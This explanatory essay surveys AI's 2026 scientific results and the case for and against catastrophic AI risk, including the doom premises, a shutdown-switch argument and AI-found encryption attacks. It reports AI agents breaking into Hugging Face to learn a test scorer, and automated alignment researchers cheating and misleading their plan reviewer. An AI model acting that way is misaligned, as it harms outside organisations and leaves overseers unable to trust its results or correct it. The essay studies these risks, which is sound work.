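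Google also reported that the system had suggested drugs for liver scarring that worked on laboratory-grown tissue. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told the magazine that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. Only a search of the literature, not the tissue experiment, could show whether the idea was new.

### The disputed enzyme system

A literature search can't find unpublished work, which became a problem in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) presented the discovery as an early result from the company's new biology laboratory, made with "only high-level direction from our scientists."

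Researchers told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. The agents processed about 210 million tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 1,000 per enzyme, so they can't have looked closely at most of the enzymes.

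One agent found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. Two genes sat beside the repeats, one for a reverse transcriptase that scientists already knew about and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Human scientists did all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, so ART might be programmable like CRISPR. But Anthropic doesn't know what ART does, and it announced the result before other scientists had reviewed it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released.

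The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the discovery matched their work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those drafts.

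Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. If that is correct, Claude found something that people had known but not published. An outsider could test this by inspecting the training data and the agents' records, which Anthropic holds. The reported search plausibly explains how an agent could have found ART without Mestre's drafts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so more than one group was close to this kind of discovery.

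Comparing Mestre's four years with Claude's 21 hours would be misleading, because the 21 hours cover only the database search. Even Anthropic says that search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The final check can take a long time for drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that its drug rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In an Insilico-sponsored trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Only 18 patients received that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

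Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib has got further. In December 2025 the company announced that the pill had worked better than a placebo in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. The pill's designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-designed. Other candidates have failed. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in May 2025, after longer follow-up didn't confirm early signs of benefit.

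Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results so far in "How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?" (2024). Between 80% and 90% of the drugs succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical rate of roughly 40% to 65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. With so few drugs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI has helped more with designing safe molecules than with finding ones that treat a disease.

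The trials also lag years behind the technology. Insilico began the work that led to rentosertib in 2019, before any chatbot could discuss biology competently. Results in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how good a drug today's models could design.

### Open-ended research with no fixed score

Research on AI itself should be easier to automate than medicine, since most of its experiments run on computers. But someone still has to decide which experiments would answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed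 what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got inconclusive negative results, and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

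The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms were the same ones the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had also argued publicly that AI will transform the world slowly. The team released the reviews and, for one project, the agents' records, so that others can judge.

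Two papers are a small sample, and the team was already planning tests with newer models. Still, the agents failed at judging when an approach wasn't working and when an answer was good enough. A system like AlphaEvolve can rely on a fixed score for both.

### Limits that ingenuity can't remove

Better models may overcome those failures, but some limits would hold for any system, however clever. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.01 °C, and the error doubles every day. After *t* days it is

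0.01 × 2ᵗ

which passes 5 °C after about nine days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To keep the error below 5 °C for 90 days, the forecast would have to start with an error of less than 4 × 10⁻²⁷ °C.

Because weather is chaotic, meteorologists generally put the limit for predicting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. AI has improved forecasts within that limit: in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested, in forecasts up to ten days ahead. Chaos doesn't prevent predictions about averages, such as that January will be colder than July. Control can also sometimes replace prediction. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at a chosen temperature, so no one has to predict how warm it will be in three months.

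Other problems need too much calculation. There are about 3 × 10²³ different round trips through 25 towns, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about ten million years to find the shortest by trying them all. Clever methods avoid most of that work, and in 2006 mathematicians used them to prove they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

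This limit often matters less in practice than in theory. Even simplified versions of protein folding are hard in this sense, yet AlphaFold usually does well, probably because real proteins have evolved to fold reliably. A route close to the shortest is also good enough for most delivery drivers.

Missing information is a stricter limit. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, but his book about it is lost, and scholars know of the idea mainly from a short passage by Archimedes. If no copy survives, no amount of intelligence can recover the wording. In science, people can often collect the missing data, but the work takes as long as the measurements do. Finding out whether a drug is safe to take for ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

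### Marginal returns to intelligence

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would benefit from a little more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. He compared this to an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots if it has run out of planes. He listed factors that can limit what intelligence can achieve, such as slow experiments, missing data, chaos, human institutions and the laws of physics.

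Suppose a research project takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and waiting. If the thinking became instant, the project would still take eight years. If better ideas also halved the number of experiments, it would take four.

Amodei's optimism about biology depends on gains of the second kind. He thinks the other limits would severely restrict intelligence at first, but that it would gradually get around many of them, for example through better instruments or more informative experiments. His best example is CRISPR. Scientists had known about its repeated DNA sequences since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise the system could edit genes. Most of that delay wasn't spent waiting for one long experiment, so better interpretation of the same evidence might have shortened it.

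His claim that AI could achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five or ten years is therefore plausible for discoveries limited mainly by a lack of ideas. It is less convincing for cures, because each one still needs trials in people.

### Whether AI can forecast better than trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about how far extra intelligence would help. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies, they accepted that machines can far surpass people at chess. But they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They thought people already forecast these events almost as accurately as chance allows. If a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning,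 even a perfect forecaster can only say 60%, and candidates with those odds will still lose about four times in ten.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs seasonal cups in which hundreds of people predict events over several months. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup, and an AI won a cup in 2026.

Luck has a large part in such a win. Metaculus compares the logarithm of the probability that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster gives an event 80% and everyone else gives it 60%, she gains

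100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6) ≈ 29 points

if it happens, and loses about 69 if it doesn't. Even if 80% was exactly right, she gains only about 9 points on average, so a single unlucky question can wipe out her advantage on seven others. A cup with a few dozen questions can identify good forecasters but not reliably pick out the best.

The win is good evidence that AI can compete with strong individual forecasters. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were writing about large advantages over trained people and teams. Even an AI that only matched the best people would change forecasting, because it could answer thousands of questions a day at little cost.

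### Whether AI can persuade better than trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. No experiment has tested exactly that on the same scale, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion more generally in four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers were at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

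| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points above control) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

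The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An advantage in speed and volume may still be enough for a campaign that wants votes.

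In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, though giving away a few pence barely goes against a person's own interests.

The effects mostly faded. Among people recontacted five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

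The results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, but the broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion seems wrong for text conversations. The results show that an AI can beat experts at changing minds using only arguments the experts could have made. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers for about 15 minutes, so the results don't show that an AI could persuade a guard to open a vault.

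## What the ability to solve new problems implies for the risk of catastrophe

An AI system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is much better at mathematics than most people expected AI to be by 2026. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on what it is trying to do, what it has access to, and whether people can stop it.

### The doom argument in four premises

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave an early version of the argument in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them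 how to control it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, worked out in "Superintelligence" (2014) what might happen if the machine wasn't docile. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025). They argued that anyone who built such a system with today's methods would cause human extinction. The argument needs four premises:

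1. People will build AI systems that are better than people at planning and invention.
2. Developers will not be able to reliably choose the goals those systems pursue.
3. The systems will gain the means to act on their goals, such as computers, money and people who do what they ask.
4. People will not be able to correct the systems in time.

In support of the second premise, Bostrom argued that a very capable system could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, without specifying its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They compare this to human taste. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because it gave them energy, but people now make sweeteners that contain almost none.

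Bostrom argued that a system with strange goals could hurt people because some steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. In one of his examples, an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into a giant computer, using the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. Alpöge and Claude settled the hypothesis in about six weeks without doing anything of the kind. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he was describing a system that would pursue its goal whatever harm that caused, and nobody has reason to think Claude was one. But it does show that a system can solve a very hard problem without unlimited resources.

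For the fourth premise, Bostrom argued that a system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, since people would otherwise change it or switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it.

The mathematical results of 2026 bear mainly on the first premise. They are strong evidence that AI can invent things, at least when it has a good checker. They are weaker evidence that it can plan, because proving a theorem doesn't involve opponents. Someone who plans to take over a company has to deal with people who hide information and change their minds.

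The results are not evidence for or against the second premise, because Lean accepts any valid proof, regardless of what the system that wrote it was trying to achieve. They are relevant to the third premise only where mathematics protects something valuable, as it does in encryption.

The Riemann proof bears indirectly on the risk of catastrophe. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said he believed the proof because the computer had accepted it, though he didn't yet understand it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Nobody has a computer program that can check a plan to reorganise a country's power grid in the same way. If an AI proposed a plan too complicated to follow, people would have to trust it or do without it. The proof also arrived about nine years before forecasters expected it, and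 people who misjudge how fast AI improves may prepare their safeguards too late.

### Why AI no better than people could still be dangerous

AI could be dangerous even if it never became more skilled than humans, contrary to the argument that it is safe because it can't outdo us. Suppose a model is as good as a competent programmer but works ten times as fast, for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. Each copy would do the work of 42 programmers. Ten thousand copies, about as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would do the work of 420,000. A criminal gang could never hire that many hackers, and some of the people it tried to use would report it to the police.

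That calculation exaggerates the danger somewhat. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, extra copies don't help much with a job that mostly involves waiting, and defenders can run copies too. But none of these limits depends on whether the model can have original ideas.

Misuse may need even less ability. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on computers around the world, using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. According to Britain's National Audit Office, it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. An AI that only found computers without the latest fixes and attacked them in known ways could do similar damage repeatedly.

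WannaCry was far from an existential catastrophe, though. People who doubt that AI can invent anything have a reason to think extinction less likely, because an AI limited to known methods would face defences people had built against those methods. They have much less reason to feel reassured about smaller-scale harm.

### What superhuman ability leaves out

Concluding that AI will destroy humans because it can outdo them is the opposite mistake, since it skips the last three premises. AlphaZero is far better at chess than any person, but that ability doesn't threaten anyone, because AlphaZero has no aim beyond the game, it can't affect anything except the board, and anyone can close the program.

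Yudkowsky would answer that AlphaZero is the wrong comparison, because companies are now building agents that can do many kinds of work and giving them access to the internet, money and other people's code. He compares the Riemann proof to enriched uranium, which doesn't explode until somebody builds a bomb, so catastrophe may depend on other conditions as well. He thinks the companies are meeting those conditions too. If so, the case for doom has to rest on evidence about what goals AI systems have, what they can access and whether people can correct them, and a proof of another famous theorem would add little to it.

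### The sceptics' case

The best sceptical arguments grant that AI may become very capable but deny that capability leads to power.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019) that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. People have that wish because their ancestors were social animals who competed for rank. A machine has no such ancestors, so it would want to dominate only if somebody built it to.

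Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered LeCun in an online debate the same year. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. With a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time if it does nothing and every time if it disables the switch. A robot built only to maximize this reward will therefore disable the switch, even without any drive to dominate people.

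LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a penalty for doing that. He is probably right about a coffee robot, because its designers can watch it misbehave and add the penalty. But designers can only penalise misbehaviour they have thought of or seen. A system that can solve new problems may also misbehave in ways nobody has thought of, so evidence of that ability counts against his argument.

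Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, distinguished intelligence from power in "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" (2023). He was less worried about superintelligence in the near term than about mediocre AI that is unreliable and widely used. Even a system that reasons badly can be dangerous if somebody connects it to something important. On this view, people should pay more attention to what they allow AI to control than to whether it can prove theorems.

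Narayanan and Kapoor make this case most fully in "AI as Normal Technology." They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people gained it mostly through tools and institutions, since human brains have barely changed in thousands of years. An AI would need access to those tools too. Companies already limit what an employee or program can do, for example by capping spending, keeping logs and requiring a second person's approval. Such controls can work even if the AI has bad goals.

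Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system would have to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. Bostrom would answer that a system with bad goals could do well in minor jobs in order to get important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for today's systems, which often reveal their faults when people use them. It becomes less convincing as systems get better at understanding what their developers want to see. Their case also depends on companies using the controls properly.

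### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

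Criminals often break into companies, so the break-ins are poor evidence of exceptional ability, but they are better evidence about the agents' goals. Nobody had authorised the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR's account suggests that they did it for the sake of a test. They didn't need to hate anyone or want power for its own sake. The attack supports the second premise on a small scale, because developers had failed to make the agents stay within their permission.

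The break-ins also bear on access and correction. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other and from the outside world, but the isolation failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. People corrected the problem only after the damage was done, and they might have less time with a more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better controls would have prevented the break-ins, but the companies that failed to apply them were among the best-informed in the world.

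### The lattice cryptography papers

Encryption is one of the few barriers that a purely mathematical discovery could remove. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results it credited to unreleased Claude models. One paper describes an attack, and the other three strengthen the case for an alternative.

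A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. A large enough one could break RSA, the encryption that protects much of the internet, so in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards to replace it. One of them, ML-KEM, helps two computers agree on a secret key. Another, ML-DSA, lets a computer sign a message so that others can tell who sent it.

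Both depend on a problem that resembles school algebra. If *x* + 2*y* = 8 and 3*x* + *y* = 9, then *x* is 2 and *y* is 3. The harder problem has hundreds of unknowns and a small random error added to every total. The usual method combines the equations, which also combines the errors until they are too large to recover the answer. Mathematicians can restate this as a problem about finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

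A table of coefficients for such a system of equations, with 256 rows and 256 columns, holds 65,536 numbers. The standards use tables in which a fixed rule produces every row from the first, so only the first row's 256 numbers need to be stored. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice. The pattern also makes encryption faster, but it might help an attacker.

Anthropic's attack is a method for quantum computers that would solve some structured-lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at very large sizes. A method can be better in theory but useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that an old method takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³.

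| Size *n* | Steps with the old method | Steps with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁵¹² |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |

The new method wins at the larger size, where neither could ever finish. At the smaller size it is hopelessly slower.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 outside researchers, assessed the papers. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the panel found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The attack also gains its advantage as the blocks in the table get bigger, but the standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks to increase security.

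Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. Anthropic had shown the work to several of the panel's members two weeks before publication. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* adds that the main claims have a formal version in Lean. But a formally verified proof doesn't settle what a result means for security, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, and working that out took people who know how the standards work.

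The other three papers, which concern lattices more widely, show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Links between problems help defenders because a code is probably safe if anyone who broke it could also solve an older problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern, while the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. Encryption based on unstructured lattices is slower than encryption based on structured ones.

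So the same ability helped both attackers, who learned where to look, and defenders, who learned where to move. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because a code can be trusted only if it survives such attempts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more worried that future technology would exploit the weakness, given how fast AI is making discoveries. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes both. The panel also expects somebody to improve the attack soon.

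In an earlier, less theoretical case, Anthropic published an attack in July on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack could recover the secret key of a small version in about three hours and 42 minutes on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that HAWK has since dropped out of consideration. No production system relied on HAWK, so the discovery did only good. A criminal who found the same weakness ten years after HAWK became a standard could have done enormous harm.

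Such discoveries can therefore help or hurt, depending on who makes them and how quickly others can respond. An attacker can use a practical attack immediately, and can store encrypted messages now to read later, while defenders need years to respond. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. They shouldn't wait for a perfect standard, because RSA is much easier for a quantum computer to break than ML-KEM. A paper of 23 November describes how AI helped make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

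The papers are modest evidence for the third premise of the doom argument. AI can find weaknesses in barriers that experts had examined for years, though nobody can yet exploit the one it found in these standards. A system trying to escape would probably use an easier method. The July break-ins didn't require breaking the mathematics of encryption.

### Whether AI will speed up its own development

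I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Such an explosion matters for the fourth premise because people would have little time to correct a system that improved itself within days.

François Chollet disagreed, arguing in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) that a mind's ability depends on its surroundings as well as its brain. Most of what people can do comes from books, tools and other people, so a cleverer brain alone wouldn't achieve much. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since better instruments and computers help scientists build better ones. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his view progress has been only roughly steady, because the remaining problems get harder.

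Yudkowsky replied that human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains, but only humans have been to the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which took days to surpass the skill at Go that humans had built up over centuries. The Go example is a good answer to the claim that minds need a civilisation to achieve much, but a weaker one on self-improvement, because AlphaGo Zero got better at Go without getting better at designing Go programs.

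*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this dispute measurable by asking when AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. The answer depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Progress in an algorithm's efficiency speeds up by itself only if the yearly gain grows by a larger percentage than the efficiency does. Suppose the efficiency is 100 and research adds 10 a year, a growth rate of 10%. Later the efficiency reaches 200. If research now adds 16 a year, growth has slowed to 8%. If it adds 20, growth is still 10%. If it adds 26, growth has risen to 13%.

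Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that progress would keep speeding up by itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has added about 9%. By their numbers, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, that makes research about 47% more productive, short of the roughly 88% needed.

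So the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself, but the researchers call their calculation rough and say the 9% has been rising. The calculation depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four times. Anthropic also said its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Alpöge's 17 million lines illustrate.

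In September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The rise over six months is more striking than the level. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead.

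An acceleration could also be temporary. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the cost of training halves and then stops falling until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. AI could then become extraordinary at those tasks and improve slowly at others. Results from 2026 somewhat fit this pattern. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while agents left alone to do AI research for six days produced papers that experts rejected.

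The doom argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. AI could surpass people at planning and invention over twenty years, and the other three premises might still hold. But slower progress would give people more chances to find problems while systems were still weak enough to correct.

### Whether AI can solve alignment

Many AI researchers today hope for what Good set as a condition, that the machine tell people how to control it. If AI can solve problems that people can't, perhaps it can solve alignment, which would remove the second premise. Alignment is unsolved, and unlike with open problems in mathematics, there is no agreed way to tell whether a proposed solution works.

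Optimists can point to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in language models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and seeking power. The models with these faults were mostly small ones that anyone can download.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a way of training the faulty model, and tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared what they had learned. They continued until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

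The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, out of a maximum of 1, it had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another got

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4

whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A method that failed to improve one of the tests got zero overall. The researchers also threw out methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

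The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also did better than no training on another test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two runs on the tendency to agree with users, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap, so that fault was reduced but not removed.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to the researchers. Each researcher had up to eight hours to suggest an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

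In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging because people may one day have to rely on a weaker AI they trust to train a stronger one that they don't trust. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They published the code and tests, so outsiders can repeat much of the work on the small models, but they can't repeat the work on Anthropic's unreleased model.

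The main objection is that all these results measure how a model behaves when it is being tested. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have goals their developers wouldn't want, and the other 80 always pass. If the bad systems recognise a test 10% of the time and behave well only then, 2 of them pass, and about 2% of the systems that pass are bad. If they recognise it 90% of the time, 18 pass, and about 18% of the systems that pass are bad. That is close to the original 20%, so the developers have learned almost nothing from the test. Training against the test could make this worse if it taught a model to behave well only when it recognised a test.

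Chen and colleagues tried to limit this in their experiments with larger models by rejecting methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. That guards against making the problem worse, but a model that could already recognise tests would still be able to. They also say their results may not apply to research that people find hard to judge, and that agents have no goal to work towards when nobody has a test for a fault.

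Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more capable one might cheat more successfully.

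Yudkowsky objects that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't tell its honest proposals from its dishonest ones. This is a serious problem for plans to hand over the whole task, but less serious for plans to hand over small pieces of it. For instance, if an AI finds an example where another model lies, people can check the example without trusting the AI that found it.

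Mathematical ability may help more directly with limiting what an AI can access than with giving it the right goals. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a formal proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. If AI can write such proofs cheaply, companies could use them to verify the software that isolates AI agents from the outside world. A proof checker could confirm each proof even if nobody trusted the AI that wrote it. People would still have to write the specification, and nobody knows how to write one that requires an AI to pursue what people intend.

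## Estimates of the danger and why they differ

People who agree that AI can solve new problems still disagree about how dangerous it is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most AI researchers who give a number choose one in between.

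### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each person got one of the three similar questions listed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The most general was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

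The median answer to that question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A few high answers can produce a gap like this. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%.

Other respondents estimated the chance that the same outcome would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers seem to depend on what a question brings to mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

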